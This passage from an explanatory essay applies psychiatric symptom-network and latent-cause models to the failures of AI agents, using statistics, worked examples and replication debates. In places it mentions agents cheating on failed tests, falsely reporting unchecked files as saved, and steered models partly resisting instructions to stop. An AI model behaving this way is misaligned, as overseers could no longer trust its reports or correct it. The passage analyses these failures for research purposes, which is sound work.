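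The bad state also lasts longer. Suppose each update picks one of the three failure types at random and uses the first formula to redraw whether it is active. Starting with all three active, an unconnected set takes 6 updates on average to reach the state with no failures. With w = 2 it takes 13, and with w = 3 it takes 72. Correcting a single failure at w = 3 achieves little, because it has a 95.3% chance of returning at its next update if the other two are still active. If all three are corrected at once, each has only a 4.7% chance of returning at its next update while the other two remain inactive.

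The example uses numbers picked for convenience. It also gives every link the same strength in both directions, which is unrealistic for agents. Writing to the wrong person can make an agent wait, but waiting can't cause the earlier message.

### When the trigger has gone

Borsboom describes the onset of a disorder in four phases. At first, no symptoms are active. Then an outside event, such as a bereavement, activates some symptoms, and these activate others. In a weakly connected network, the activity dies down after the event. Borsboom interprets normal grief this way, although it can look just like depression for a while. In a strongly connected network, the symptoms sustain each other and the person stays ill. A person without symptoms can therefore still be vulnerable if the links between their potential symptoms are strong.

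Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016), in *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System*, simulated this process with 14 symptoms. They took the thresholds and link strengths from interviews with 8,973 twins. At each time step, a symptom's chance of being active depended on which symptoms had been active at the step before:

P(symptom i active at time t) = σ(−bᵢ + c × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Xⱼ(t−1) + S)

bᵢ is the threshold, which counts against activation here. Wᵢⱼ is the estimated link between symptoms i and j, and Xⱼ is 1 if symptom j was active and 0 if it wasn't. S is outside stress, and c makes all the links stronger or weaker. The three-failure example is the same rule with b = 3, every c × W equal to w, and no stress.

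With weak connections (c = 0.8) and no stress, the simulated person sometimes developed up to seven symptoms and then recovered without help. With strong connections (c = 2), symptoms built up quickly and never went away. The team then gradually raised the stress from −15 to 15 and lowered it again. In the weakly connected network, symptoms rose and fell smoothly with stress. The strongly connected network showed hysteresis, jumping from no symptoms to all 14 when stress reached about 2 but not jumping back until stress had fallen to about −4.

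Borsboom says that this line of work proved hysteresis exists in realistic symptom networks, which seems to overstate the evidence. The link strengths come from differences between thousands of people, but the simulation uses them as if they described changes within one person. The clearest hysteresis appeared only after Cramer and colleagues doubled the link strengths. The doubled network also became depressed in the simulation without any stress, which they suggest may correspond to depressions that seem to come out of nowhere. That means the network isn't a very good model of a healthy person who falls ill after losing a spouse and stays ill.

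Hoekstra, de Ron and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the dynamics of idiographic network models to the network theory*, tested how far the result depends on the choice of model. Using nine depression symptoms from the same twin study, they confirmed that stronger links can create a second, unhealthy stable state, but only for some thresholds and link strengths. The result also depends on whether an absent symptom is coded as 0 or −1. An absent symptom coded as 0 has no influence on the others, but one coded as −1 helps keep the others absent, and in that case stronger links make the healthy state more stable too.

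The same choice between explanations arises for agents, though this is an inference. An agent's run may have gone well so far only because nothing was present to cause trouble, or because each correct step made the next more likely to be correct. In the second case, strong links between steps would help an agent that starts well and harm one that starts badly.

Many of the patient studies that Hoekstra and colleagues cite found that stronger links go with worse illness, but several found no association. Most studies that follow individuals use a different model, in which each variable fluctuates around a fixed average. That model has only one stable state, so it can't show a jump between health and illness, whatever the data contain. Many of these studies also measure passing moods instead of symptoms. According to *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system* (2015), patients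 describe their normal state and their depressions as two distinct states, which fits the theory, but nobody had tested the idea systematically by then.

### How researchers estimate a network

In the worked example, the link strengths were given, but researchers have to infer them from records of which symptoms people have. They usually start by removing indirect associations.

For scores on a continuous scale, the tool is the partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables are related once the others are held fixed. With three variables, the formula is

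r_AB·C = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

Suppose that insomnia correlates with fatigue at 0.6, fatigue with poor concentration at 0.6, and insomnia with poor concentration at 0.36. The partial correlation between insomnia and poor concentration, with fatigue held fixed, is zero because its numerator is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0. The network therefore has no edge between them, and fatigue accounts for their whole correlation.

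Researchers fit the Ising model to symptoms that are either present or absent. *Major Stress-Related Symptoms During the Lockdown*, an Italian survey study, explains the usual procedure. The software uses logistic regression to predict each symptom from all the others. This gives two estimates for each pair of symptoms, one from each direction, and their average becomes the edge.

Fourteen symptoms have 91 possible edges and 120 symptoms have 7,140, so some edges will look real by chance. Regularisation deals with this by penalising the total size of the coefficients, which pushes the small ones to exactly zero and makes the network sparser and easier to read. A missing edge may mean that there is no link, or only that the link was too weak to detect in the sample. Marsman, Huth and colleagues (2022) developed a Bayesian alternative in *Objective Bayesian Edge Screening and Structure Selection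 for Ising Networks*.

*The Network Structure of Symptoms of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (Boschloo, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2015) applied the standard method to 120 symptoms of twelve disorders in 34,653 American adults. By its edge counts, 75% of the possible links within disorders were present, compared with about 3.5% of those between disorders. Depression and generalised anxiety were connected mainly through symptoms they share, such as poor sleep, as the idea of bridge symptoms predicts.

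Some of that structure came from the interview. People who reported neither low mood nor loss of interest weren't asked the remaining questions about depression, and their missing answers were recorded as "no". This makes the symptoms of depression look more tightly linked than they are. Boschloo and colleagues consider the practice questionable for 45 of the 120 symptoms. Agent logs can have the same problem. Only an agent that has sent a message can wait too long for a reply, so sending a message to the wrong person and waiting too long for a reply will be associated partly by definition.

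The choice of runs can also introduce error. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* examines the bias that arises when researchers include only people with some minimum number of symptoms. Suppose the three failure types in the example above are independent, each with a probability of 4.7%, and only runs with at least one failure are kept. A skipped check then appears in 4.7% of the runs with a false belief and in 51% of the runs without one, as if false beliefs prevented skipped checks. Collections of failed runs, like the 95 that Wang and colleagues annotated, can have this kind of bias.

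Even a well-estimated edge is only a statistical association. It has no direction, and a shared latent cause can produce the same edge. Networks from surveys also describe differences between people, and *Network analysis of multivariate data in psychological science* (Borsboom, Deserno and colleagues, 2021) warns that these need not match the processes within any one person. *Network models of psychopathology and comorbidity* (Hood and Lovett, 2010) points out that if each person has a different network, researchers may have to study people individually, which brings its own difficulties. Studying agents individually is easier because an experimenter can run the same model on the same task a thousand times.

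### Symptom networks inside language models

Lee and colleagues' study of depression and mania in language models tests the theory with interventions, so it avoids several of these problems. The first version, from April 2025, covers 14 symptoms in one model, Gemma-2-27B. The revised version covers 12 symptoms in 12 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families.

Lee and colleagues define a symptom in an AI system as a distinct pattern of thought or behaviour that causes problems and appears across different contexts. They don't claim that the models feel anything. They started with the usual lists of symptoms for depression and mania, then removed those that can't apply to a model, such as disturbed sleep, and those that would be normal in one, such as a lack of emotion. They also removed faults in how a mind processes information, such as poor attention. The remaining symptoms form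 six opposed pairs, including guilt versus lack of remorse, low self-esteem versus grandiosity, and risk aversion versus risk-seeking.

The team trained a sparse autoencoder with labelled sentences to find these symptoms inside the models. Language models wrote the sentences, which expressed, acknowledged, analysed or denied each kind of thought. Training encouraged one feature per symptom to activate only on sentences that expressed or acknowledged it. The team could then use each feature to measure its symptom and, through steering, to increase it.

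Two details of the 50-step experiment make its result more convincing. The team steered the model only while it answered four of the 30 questions, those closest to the chosen symptom. If other symptoms appeared in the remaining 26 answers, the steering could only have affected them through the text of earlier answers. The model also never saw its own previous answer to the question it was answering, so a symptom couldn't persist just because the model copied that answer.

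The team then applied causal discovery algorithms, which infer what variables influence others, to the record of how the symptoms rose and fell. The estimated networks contained loops, and those of larger models had more and stronger links. These links are still statistical estimates, but they come from data in which experimenters had switched on individual symptoms, which is impossible in a survey.

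The researchers also tested whether a model is harder to correct when several symptoms are active. They activated either one symptom or several, kept the overall strength of activation comparable, and told the model to stop. The model largely complied when one symptom was active, but the instruction only partly suppressed the symptoms when there were several. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but the extra resistance from having several symptoms active grew with model size, and it was reversed in most models below 4 billion parameters.

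Lee and colleagues attribute the resistance to loops between the symptoms. However, their comparison changed the number of active symptoms and kept the links the same, so it can't separate the effect of the loops from that of having more symptoms to suppress. A better test would be to weaken the links and check whether the resistance disappears.

A sceptic could say that the models were only keeping their story consistent, since a model that has just described itself as worthless will naturally go on to describe itself as sad. The researchers reply that a single active symptom makes a more consistent story than several do, so if consistency were the explanation, the single symptom should have been harder to correct. They concede that their experiments don't cleanly rule out every alternative, and that the models probably learned the links from human writing. The second point doesn't count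 against the network view, because learned associations can still link one symptom to another.

The experiment's design limits what it can show about agents at work. People have written a great deal about guilt and low mood, so a model can learn from text that one follows the other. A skipped check leads to a false belief through what happens during a task. The agent doesn't check whether a file exists, the file is missing, and the next step assumes it is there. The experiment had no files, tools or outside results that could contradict the model. The instructions also told each model to describe itself as capable of subjective experience, which has little in common with a coding task.

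The choice of symptoms also matters, because Lee and colleagues left out faults of processing, the candidates that most resemble an agent's ordinary errors. An agent losing track of its instructions, for example, is closer to poor attention than to guilt. And because steering started each episode, the study can't show how often one symptom would trigger another without it.

### Which failures belong in the network

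Borsboom's second principle takes the nodes from diagnostic manuals. He admits this is strict, but argues that a simple theory that researchers can correct with data is better than a complicated one that fits anything. There is no such manual for AI agents. Different teams use different lists of failure types, and the choice of list affects the result.

In the insomnia example, if researchers forget to record fatigue, no recorded variable explains the correlation of 0.36 between insomnia and poor concentration, so the network gains an edge between them. De Boer (2025), in *Reimagining psychiatry*, illustrates how the choice of nodes changes the local features of a network, which would include how central a symptom appears. She proposes judging the network approach by whether it helps scientists, clinicians and patients reason about what could happen, because she thinks asking only how accurately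 it mirrors reality leads nowhere. This standard may suit therapists, but it seems too lenient for agents, because an engineer can block a failure and find out whether the supposed link exists.

Two nodes may also measure the same thing. In Boschloo and colleagues' network, poor sleep as a symptom of depression and poor sleep as a symptom of anxiety are separate nodes with a strong edge between them. That edge may reflect little more than people giving the same answer when asked twice. These near-duplicates account for much of the connection between the two disorders, which weakens the evidence for bridge symptoms.

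In 2010, Cramer and colleagues proposed a partial solution, merging symptoms that overlap completely. Partial overlap is harder to handle, and it is common among agent failures. Suppose an agent, without looking in the folder, reports that a file has been saved. One annotator might call this a skipped check, another a false belief, and a third might record both. Borsboom's definition of causation suggests a stricter rule, though he doesn't apply it this way. Under this rule, two failure types deserve separate nodes only if somebody could change one without changing the other. An experimenter can force the agent to look in the folder, or can let it look and then tell it falsely that the file is there. The skipped check and the false belief therefore deserve separate nodes, even if they nearly always appear together.

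### Causes outside the network

Responses to the 2010 paper raised a more basic objection. In a commentary, Penke and colleagues (2010) agreed that networks might resolve some puzzles about diagnosis, but argued that they can't explain where a disorder comes from. *Extending the network perspective on comorbidity* (2010) proposed adding latent causes to the model.

The theory addresses this with an external field of conditions outside the network, which can include abnormal brain function. These conditions make the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. An outside condition that acts on every symptom and never goes away is a latent cause. If defenders of the theory can add such conditions whenever the links between symptoms fail to explain the data, no pattern of symptoms can count against the theory.

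An experiment can show whether the links between failures are mainly what sustains them. In the "Alex Turner" run, the harness's prompts to continue could count as an outside condition that acted on every turn, while the agent's accumulating replies that it was waiting would be the network sustaining itself. An experimenter could delete the earlier replies from the context but keep the prompts and the record of the original message. If the agent still waits just as often, the earlier replies weren't what kept it waiting.

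## Why failure records alone cannot decide between the views

Logs of finished runs are far more plentiful than experiments of this kind, but in the simplest case they can't settle the dispute. A network with equally strong links gives every combination of failures exactly the same probability as a suitable latent-cause model does, so more records of the same kind could not distinguish the two.

### Turning a network into a latent cause

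The example with three failure types gave each combination the weight e^(τ × number active + w × number of active pairs). If s failures are active, they form s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so we can also write the weight as

weight = e^(a s + c s²), where a = τ − w/2 and c = w/2

The links affect the weight only through the term e^(c s²). Without it, the weight would be a product with one factor for each active failure, so the failures would be independent.

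In a lecture published in 1968, the mathematician Mark Kac replaced this term with an integral over a new variable, θ:

e^(c s²) = (1/√π) ∫ e^(2√c s θ − θ²) dθ

We can check this by rewriting the exponent on the right as c s² − (θ − √c s)². The factor e^(c s²) doesn't depend on θ, so it comes out of the integral. The remaining bell curve has area √π, which cancels the 1/√π.

With the integral in place of e^(c s²), the weight for a fixed θ is e^(−θ²) × e^(s(a + 2√c θ)). The square of s has gone. Since s only counts the active failures, the last factor splits into one piece per failure, which makes the failures independent once θ is held fixed. Each then has the probability

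P(active | θ) = σ(a + 2√c θ)

This is a one-factor model for failures that either occur or don't. Psychologists call it the Rasch model and use it to score tests, with θ as a pupil's ability. To turn each piece into a probability, we divide it by 1 + e^(a + 2√c θ) and multiply the density of θ by the same factor to compensate. For three failure types, the density of θ is then proportional to e^(−θ²) × (1 + e^(a + 2√c θ))³.

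*Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) and *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) both give this proof. Applying the proof to the example with τ = −3 and w = 3 produces a θ whose distribution has two peaks, near 0 and near 3.7. Each failure has a 1.1% chance of being active at θ = 0 and a 98.9% chance at θ = 3.67. Somebody who suspected that the agent alternates between good and bad periods would therefore find a hidden cause that fits perfectly, even though direct links alone produced the data.

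Links of different strengths usually require several hidden variables. Kruis and Maris show that the number depends on the table of link strengths and can be almost as large as the number of failure types. The hidden variables also aren't unique. Marsman and colleagues derived two sets from the same network, and the main factor looked very different in each. An explanation with eleven hidden causes for twelve failure types may fit the data, but it has little in common with the claim that one weakness causes them all. The equivalence is therefore a serious problem mainly when the failures are all linked about equally.

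Kruis and Maris add selection as an explanation, which needs neither links nor a hidden cause. Suppose three failure types are independent and each occurs in half of all runs. A team building a dataset keeps every run with none or all of the failures, because these are the clearest examples, but only 5% of the others. In the dataset, 43.5% of runs have no failures and 43.5% have all three, just as in the network with w = 3. Selection can therefore make failures appear to promote one another, as well as to prevent one another.

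### What the records can still rule out

Some patterns of correlation contradict a single latent cause. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp, 2016) proves that if one factor produces a set of normally distributed scores, holding the other scores fixed must bring the correlation between any two closer to zero. The published version (2018) extends the result to any subset of the other scores and derives a statistical test from it.

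Suppose false beliefs correlate at 0.5 with skipped checks and at 0.6 with guessed addresses, but skipped checks and guessed addresses correlate at only 0.1. Holding guessed addresses fixed raises the correlation between false beliefs and skipped checks from 0.5 to 0.55. A single latent cause can't explain this pattern, because the squared loading for false beliefs would have to be 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 3, and a squared loading can't exceed 1. The pattern would make sense if skipped checks and guessed addresses each led to false beliefs and were nearly unrelated to each other, but two latent causes could also produce it.

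Missing edges are another clue, but they don't rule out a single latent cause. *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom, 2016) implies that a single latent cause of all the failures would produce an edge between every pair of failure types. These edges can be very weak, though. If 14 failure types all correlate at 0.5, each partial correlation is 0.5 / (1 + 12 × 0.5) ≈ 0.07. With a sample of a few hundred runs, the usual penalty on small coefficients could easily remove many of these edges, so the estimated network could be sparse even if a single latent cause produced all the failures.

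The shape of θ's distribution is of limited help in choosing between the views. When Marsman and colleagues simulated networks of 20 nodes, a latent variable with a bell-shaped distribution fitted the data if the links were weak, but not if they were stronger, because the true distribution then had two humps. A two-humped distribution counts against a bell-shaped latent cause, but an agent that starts some runs in a careless state and others in a normal one would also produce it.

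A finding of one factor is also weaker evidence than a finding of several. According to *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (2020), if one hidden factor affects another over time and the system settles down, a single round of measurement will show only one factor. A researcher who scores agents only at the end of their runs could therefore mistake two factors for one.

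Comparing how well network and latent-cause models fit is risky even when the models aren't exactly equivalent. In a critique of research on general factors, van Bork and co-authors warn that the competing models are often almost indistinguishable statistically, so chance differences between samples lead to very different theories. A network's fit to the data it was estimated from is weak evidence for it. *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models* therefore tests a network estimated from 1,800 Americans' intelligence test scores on data from 1,112 Hungarians. Testing a network estimated from one set of agent runs on another set would be a similar safeguard, although a network that passed could still have an equivalent latent-cause model.

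### Blocking the skipped check

The two explanations come apart when somebody intervenes. In the network with w = 3, each failure is active 50% of the time. Suppose the harness now forces the agent to perform the check, so that it can't skip it. The false belief and the repeated invalid action can still occur, with these weights:

- neither active: 1
- one active, in two possible ways: 2 × e^(−3) = 0.100
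- both active: e^(−6 + 3) = 0.050

The weights sum to 1.149. Half of the middle weight and all of the last come from cases where the false belief is active, so its probability is (0.050 + 0.050) / 1.149 = 8.7%. In the equivalent latent-cause model, forcing the check does not change θ, so the probability of the false belief stays at 50%.

Selecting runs from the logs in which the agent happened to perform the check can't replace this experiment, because both models predict false beliefs in 8.7% of those runs. In the network, performing the check removes one source of false beliefs, while in the latent-cause model it suggests that θ was already low, and low-θ runs contain few false beliefs anyway.

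Marsman and colleagues point out that the records collected after an intervention will again have two equivalent descriptions. A defender of the latent cause could say that the forced check made the agent more careful in general, and so changed θ. This is plausible for a language model, because a forced check adds text to its context. A useful control would add a tool result of the same length that contains no information about the fact being checked.

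### Accidents, unemployment and an urn

The order in which errors happen often doesn't solve the problem, even though causes come before their effects. An urn with coloured balls shows why.

The urn, known as a Pólya urn, starts with 1 failure ball and 9 success balls. At each step, somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. The first draw is a failure with probability 1/10. After a failure, the urn has 2 failure balls out of 11, so the second draw is a failure with probability 2/11. After a success, that probability is 1/11. Each failure makes later failures more likely because it adds a failure ball to the urn.

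Now suppose instead that each run has its own failure rate p, which nothing in the run changes. The rates vary between runs according to a Beta(1,9) distribution, whose density is 9(1 − p)⁸. The average of p is 1/10, which is the chance of failure at the first step. The average of p² is 2/110, so the chance of failure at the second step after a failure at the first is (2/110) / (1/10) = 2/11. After a success at the first step, it is (1/10 − 2/110) / (9/10) = 1/11.

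The match holds for sequences of any length. In the urn, the probability of two failures followed by a success is (1 × 2 × 9) / (10 × 11 × 12), or 1.4%. Any other order of two failures and a success has the same probability, because the same three numbers appear in the numerator in a different order. For the constant rates, the probability is the average of p²(1 − p), which is also 1.4%.

This problem is familiar from the study of industrial accidents. In 1920 the statisticians Major Greenwood and Udny Yule modelled accidents among British munitions workers, a few of whom had far more accidents than the rest. They could explain the counts by assuming that each worker had a different but constant liability to accidents, which later writers called accident proneness. But the same counts follow if all workers start with the same risk and each accident raises a worker's risk of another.

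*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) gives two explanations for why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Under structural state dependence, the spell of unemployment itself raises the later risk, perhaps because skills fade. Under heterogeneity, some people were harder to employ all along, and the apparent effect of the earlier spell is spurious. The distinction matters for policy because a temporary job would have lasting benefits only if state dependence is real. The same question arises for AI agents, where it is whether preventing the first error would also reduce later ones.

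The difficulty also affects links between different variables. *Simultaneity in Binary Outcome Models with an Application to Employment for Couples* (2022) examines whether a husband's employment affects his wife's. Their employment could also be related because spouses' unobserved characteristics are correlated. Similarly, two types of failure in the same run could be related because a difficult task can make both more likely.

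Nerlove (2014), in *Individual Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, notes that heterogeneity may come partly from path dependence, meaning the effects of earlier events, so it need not be inborn. Two copies of an agent that were identical at step 1 can be very different at step 40. A researcher whose records start at step 40 would count the difference as heterogeneity, though earlier errors may have caused it.

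### What the order of errors shows

A constant hidden rate makes one strong prediction, that the order of failures carries no information. For example, a run with two failures (F) and one success (S) is equally likely to be FFS, FSF or SFF.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing at the first step, a 50% chance after a failure, and a 5% chance after a success. Two failures then a success (FFS) has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, while two failures separated by a success (FSF) has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Enough records would show that adjacent failures are far more common than separated ones, which would rule out a constant failure rate.

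Finding that failures are more likely right after other failures would not rule out a hidden cause that changes over time. Imagine an agent that is either lost or on track. It fails at every step when lost and never fails when on track. It starts out lost 10% of the time, stays lost from one step to the next 50% of the time, and goes from on track to lost 5% of the time. Its failures don't affect later steps. Yet every sequence of successes and failures has the same probability as it would if the agent had a 10% chance of failing at the first step and each failure raised the chance of failing at the next step from 5% to 50%. If somebody corrected a failure without reorienting the lost agent, its chance of failing at the next step would still be 50%. If the failure itself were the cause, the correction would reduce that chance to 5%.

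*Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for data that follow people over time. If some orders of outcomes are more common than others, a stable hidden type can't be the whole explanation. But the result doesn't distinguish between state dependence, lingering random influences and types that change. The periods compared also need to have similar circumstances. In an agent's run, the last steps may be harder than the first, which alone would make errors cluster near the end.

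Economists can estimate state dependence from such data if they assume that the hidden differences are fixed. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) studies how many time periods the estimate requires. The assumption of fixed differences is hard to accept for an agent, because its context grows with every step and its internal state can change with the context, as the rise in task badness before cheating suggests.

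Agents can provide evidence that ordinary records of people can't, because a researcher can save each run that fails at its first step and sample its second step a hundred times. If failures worked like the urn, every saved run would have the same failure rate at that step, 2/11. If each run had its own constant rate, the rates would vary around an average of 2/11, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Nobody has to correct an error to make this comparison, but the researcher needs a working copy of the agent, not just a log.

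### Abilities that strengthen one another

Spearman's g has the same problem. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that mental abilities help each other grow. For instance, a child with a good memory may learn words faster, and a large vocabulary may make it easier to remember things. *Exploratory graph analysis* credits them with showing that a fully connected network can produce data that look as if a general factor caused them.

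A simplified version of the theory fits in one line. When development is complete, each ability is

x_i = K_i + m × (sum of the other abilities)

Here K_i is the level that ability i would reach alone, and m is how much each ability gains from the others. Suppose there are three abilities, m = 0.2, and the K values are uncorrelated with equal variance. Solving the equations gives x₁ proportional to 4K₁ + K₂ + K₃, and x₂ to K₁ + 4K₂ + K₃. Their variances are then proportional to 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 and their covariance to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, so they correlate at 9/18 = 0.5, as does every other pair. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.71 fits these correlations perfectly, although there is no general ability in this example.

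Marsman and colleagues mention another explanation of the same pattern that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916. Different tests may draw on some of the same mental processes, so their scores would correlate even without a single general ability.

Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor could in principle have a mutualist origin, because training a model to be honest may also make it less sycophantic, and vice versa. This is an inference, since Petrova and Burden did not follow models through training. Even if it is correct, the latent-cause view of an agent's run would remain largely intact. The influences between traits would have acted during training, before the run's first step, and left the model with a fixed property that can act as a latent cause of many kinds of error in the run.

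### Models that contain both

Epskamp and colleagues combine latent causes and links in one model:

Σ = Λ Ψ Λᵀ + Δ (I − Ω)⁻¹ Δ

Σ contains the variances and covariances of the failure types. Λ contains the loadings on the latent causes, Ψ contains the variances and covariances of those causes, and Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped. Ω contains the edges that remain between failure types after accounting for the latent causes. I is the identity matrix, and Δ sets the scale of what the latent causes do not explain.

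If every entry of Ω is zero, the failures have no links to each other and the equation is a latent-cause model with local independence. If every entry of Λ is zero, the latent causes have no effect and the equation is a pure network. If both have nonzero entries, it is a residual network model. Epskamp and colleagues also describe a latent network model, in which the edges connect the latent causes. For example, an agent's poor memory for instructions might be linked to its carelessness, while its failures have no effect on each other.

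The motivating example for the residual network is a health questionnaire that asks people whether they can walk more than a kilometre and whether they can walk a few hundred metres. Anyone who can walk more than a kilometre can also walk a few hundred metres, so the answers will be related even among people in equally good health. Still, it would be odd to conclude that general health influences neither answer.

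The combined model works only if its residual network has fairly few edges. A residual network with every possible edge could explain all the covariances by itself, so the data would provide no evidence about the latent causes. In simulations, Epskamp and colleagues' search for edges rarely found false ones but missed real ones in small samples. Since edges have no direction, an engineer can't tell which error to prevent, even from a model that fits well.

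For an agent's run, it is more natural to include time. The equations below add direct links to the earlier description of a hidden state that errors can raise:

P(failure j at step t) = σ(τ_j + λ_j θ_t + Σ_k w_kj x_k(t−1))

θ_(t+1) = φ θ_t + Σ_j β_j x_j(t) + noise

x_j(t) is 1 if failure j occurs at step t and 0 if it doesn't. Past failures can act directly, through the links w_kj, or they can change the hidden state through β_j. This model is an extension for comparing the two views, and no study cited so far has fitted it to agents. Each view is a special case:

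| Assumption | Explanation | Does the order of errors matter? | Does preventing one error reduce later ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0, β = 0, θ constant | Fixed latent cause | No | No |
| w = 0, β = 0, θ changes | Changing latent cause | Yes | No |
| λ = 0, w > 0 | Network with direct links | Yes | Yes |
| w = 0, λ > 0, β > 0 | Hidden state that errors raise | Yes | Yes |

The urn isn't in the table because its failures have effects that never fade, which is why their order doesn't matter there.

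Researchers can't learn from preventing an error whether it leads to other errors directly or by raising a hidden state. Marsman and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed intervention stops working once symptoms can affect the latent variable. In the cheating experiment, for example, a researcher with access to the model's activations could go further by leaving the failed tests in the agent's context and using steering to hold task badness at its earlier level. If the failed tests then no longer led to more cheating, their effect would have passed through the hidden state. If cheating still increased, there would have to be another route, such as a direct link or a part of the state that the steering had missed.

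## Whether symptom networks replicate

An edge that appears in one sample but not in the next is a poor guide to treatment, whether or not a latent cause would fit the data equally well. Since 2017, two groups of psychologists have disagreed about how often edges in psychiatric symptom networks fail to replicate, mostly using the same data.

### Two national surveys

Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability*, compared symptoms of depression and generalised anxiety in two national surveys with closely matched methods, one with 9,282 respondents and the other with 8,841. For each survey, they estimated the four types of network in use at the time. An association network shows the plain correlation between each pair of symptoms. A regularised concentration network shows the associations that remain after holding the other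 symptoms fixed and penalising small coefficients. A relative importance network shows how much each symptom helps predict each of the others. A directed acyclic graph connects symptoms with arrows that may not form loops.

The association networks were stable, but the other three types weren't. Only 13% to 21% of the edges were consistent across the six networks of those types (three per survey). As many as 44% of the symptoms ranked as the most influential on at least one measure of centrality.

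Forbes and colleagues suspected that much of the trouble came from measurement error in the individual symptoms. In the earlier example, fatigue correlated at 0.6 with both insomnia and poor concentration, and fully accounted for the link between them. If 30% of the variance in the fatigue scores is noise, both correlations with fatigue drop to 0.5, and the partial correlation between insomnia and poor concentration rises from 0 to 0.14. This adds a false edge to the network, and a larger sample would only make the edge look more certain.

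In *False alarm?*, Borsboom, Fried and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same data with the same methods and reached the opposite conclusion. In their analysis, all the network models replicated very well between the surveys and between random halves of each survey. They attributed the difference partly to debatable measures of replication and to a departure from the standard routine for relative importance networks.

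They also objected that Forbes and colleagues had expected different types of network to match, and they seem to be right. Suppose insomnia and worry each cause fatigue and have no other connection. A correct directed graph then has two arrows, but a correct concentration network also has an edge between insomnia and worry, because among equally tired people, those who sleep well are more likely to worry. The two networks would differ even with unlimited data and no mistakes. The 13% to 21% figure therefore mixes differences between methods with differences between surveys, and is not a replication rate.

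### Questions that nobody asked

*False alarm?* also objected that the interviews skipped questions, which strongly distorted the correlations between symptoms. Unasked questions typically count as "no", as they did in Boschloo and colleagues' survey.

Suppose that 30% of people sleep badly, 30% are tired, and the two problems are unrelated. Out of 1,000 people, 200 say yes to an opening question unrelated to either problem. The interviewer asks only those 200 about sleep and tiredness, and finds 60 who sleep badly and 60 who are tired, including 18 with both problems. The other 800 skip these questions and are recorded as having neither problem. In the data, 30% of the bad sleepers are tired (18 of 60), compared with 4.5% of everybody else (42 of 940). The skipped questions alone produce a correlation of 0.26.

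Adding the opening question to the network as a node is of limited help. Nobody in the data is recorded as sleeping badly without having answered yes to that question, so in an Ising model the best-fitting edge between the question and poor sleep is infinitely strong, and the value the software reports depends on its regularization penalty.

Skipped questions can also make replication look better than it is. Two surveys that skip the same questions will produce the same false edges, so finding an edge in both does not show that it reflects a link between symptoms.

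Forbes and colleagues stood by their conclusion in *Further evidence that psychopathology networks have limited replicability and utility* (2017). They pointed out that they had also compared ten sets of random halves within each survey, and that replicability was limited there too, even though the halves didn't differ in country or questionnaire. They had aimed to test network features as published studies interpret them. This is a fair defence of looking at individual edges, since a recommendation to treat insomnia because of its edges depends on those edges replicating. It doesn't justify the comparison between different types of network.

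### Four samples of trauma patients

In 2018 Eiko Fried and a group of collaborators compared networks of 16 symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in four samples of patients. Epskamp, Isvoranu and Cheung (2021), in *Meta-analytic Gaussian Network Aggregation*, describe the samples, which included almost 2,800 people in all:

- 526 patients at a Dutch centre for severe disorders and complex histories of trauma
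- 365 patients at a Dutch outpatient clinic for anxiety and related disorders
- 926 Danish soldiers who had been deployed
- 956 refugees living in Denmark, about 30% of whom had lasting psychotic symptoms related to their trauma

Fried's group found several statistically significant differences between the networks and took them as real differences between the groups of patients. Forbes and colleagues later reanalysed the same four samples and presented the differences as evidence of poor replicability. It is hard to tell from these samples which reading is right, because the groups differed in nationality, type of trauma and severity, and between them filled in three different questionnaires.

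Epskamp and colleagues tried to separate what the samples shared from what they didn't. Of the 120 possible edges, 49 were present with equal strength in all four samples and 61 were absent from all four. Another three were present in all four but with different strengths, and seven were present in only some. The samples therefore agreed on 92% of the edges, but the search favored agreement because it started from a single shared network and added a difference only when the fit improved enough to justify it. When the choice was only between one network for all samples and a separate network for each, separate networks fitted better.

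A larger meta-analysis by the same three researchers, covering 52 datasets on post-traumatic stress, also found large differences between datasets. After accounting for sampling error, the correlation between a given pair of symptoms varied across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.18. If two symptoms correlate at 0.4 on average and the standard deviation is 0.14, about a third of populations will have a correlation below 0.26 or above 0.54. Even so, networks from single datasets corresponded well to the combined network.

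The strongest edges in the combined network linked hypervigilance to being easily startled, avoiding inner reminders to avoiding outer ones, and emotional numbness to feeling detached. Each pair comes close to describing one complaint in two ways, so the most dependable edges may be the least informative.

### Changed edges and sampling error

Forbes and colleagues reanalyzed the trauma samples in a 2019 paper, *Quantifying the reliability and replicability of psychopathology network characteristics*. The paper also included a simpler case, in which 403 people reported 16 symptoms of depression and anxiety twice, one week apart. Many edges changed between the two weeks. The standard test for comparing networks repeatedly shuffles the data between the two samples to see how large a difference chance can produce, and here it found no significant difference. Forbes and colleagues thought this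 discredited the test, since the networks "in fact" had "a multitude of differences".

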